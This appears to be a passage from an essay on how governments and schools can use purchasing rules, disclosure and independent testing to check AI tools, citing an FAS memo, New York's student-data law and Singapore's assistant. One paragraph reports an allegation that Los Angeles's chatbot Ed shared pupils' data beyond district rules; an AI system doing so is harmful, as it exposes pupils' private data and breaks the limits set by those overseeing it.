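A government that doesn't want to wait for new laws can refuse to buy unsafe products. The Federation of American Scientists published a memo by J.B. Branch in June 2026 that proposes six steps for US states and the federal education department:

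1. Set statewide rules for buying AI.
2. Require an assessment of the likely effects of high-risk systems.
3. Ban or strictly limit predictive policing and analytics derived from law enforcement in schools.
4. Encourage schools to monitor performance and respond to incidents.
5. Create state programmes that give technical help and hold suppliers to account.
6. Train superintendents and other senior administrators.

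Statewide rules and technical help would give districts bargaining power they lack when buying alone. The limit on predictive policing doesn't rely on transparency. Branch seems to think some uses are too dangerous for schools however well the supplier documents them.

One of Branch's examples shows why conditions alone are not enough. Los Angeles launched a chatbot called Ed in 2024, and the start-up that built it collapsed within months. A former senior engineer at the company said the chatbot had shared pupils' data more widely than the district's rules allowed. The public learned of the alleged breach from the engineer rather than from an inspection.

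New York State makes disclosure a condition of contract, but for privacy rather than accuracy. Under a 2014 law, a company that receives pupils' data must agree to a security and privacy plan. The school district must publish what the company will use the data for, how long the contract lasts and how parents can challenge incorrect data. This gives parents information about suppliers that parents elsewhere often can't get. It didn't prevent a major breach. In December 2024 an intruder used a stolen login to copy records from PowerSchool, a company that serves schools across North America, and New York districts were among those affected. The published information described what suppliers had promised but didn't show whether their security worked.

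A state buying an essay grader could write a test into the contract. It could run 1,000 essays with known marks through the grader before paying, publish the error rates for each group of pupils, and keep the right to repeat the test and cancel the contract if the rates get worse. An English school trust could similarly copy the product safety standards into its contracts and add the numbers they lack.

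### False confidence, and the need for outsiders to check

Critics object that explanations can make people trust a system more than they should. A claim that a product is safe can do this on a larger scale than any single explanation, since a head teacher who reads that it exceeds the government's standards may ask fewer questions about it. Poth (2026), in *AI Transparency in Schools Starts With Questions and Conversation*, reports that families and staff keep asking her which tools are safe, what happens to pupils' data and who vets the tools. She recommends plain language and a named contact. This is good advice, but a clear, friendly notice can also create too much trust if it makes parents think somebody has vetted a product when nobody has.

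Defenders of disclosure reply that, without it, no outsider can tell a careful safety test from a careless one. If a filter fails on a share $p$ of harmful prompts, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests in a row is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A filter that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all of 20 tests. To be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs the filter to pass about 300 tests without a failure. A supplier could say "Our product passed all our safety tests" in either case, so the claim can't be judged without knowing the number and type of prompts used.

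In a letter to The Straits Times' *Forum* (2026), a reader similarly argues that the safeguards on the AI learning assistant in Singapore's schools "describe intentions rather than outcomes". The assistant runs only when a teacher activates it, allows a cap on interactions, and prompts pupils to think. The writer calls these safeguards sensible but points out that in February the education minister had no local data on whether AI use erodes cognitive abilities.

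The objection holds for reasons and reassurances, which can persuade people whether or not they are true. It applies much less to test results that someone else can reproduce. Publishing every test prompt would be a mistake, because suppliers could tune their products to pass and pupils could learn which tricks work. A certifier could keep the prompts secret and publish their number and type, and how often the product failed.

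Schools can also test what pupils can do without the software, and no supplier controls that test. Menard suggests that school boards run a pilot before approving wider use, and judge it by what students can explain without AI. The Turkish researchers found the harm by testing pupils without the software, because practice scores alone would have made the ordinary chatbot look like a success.
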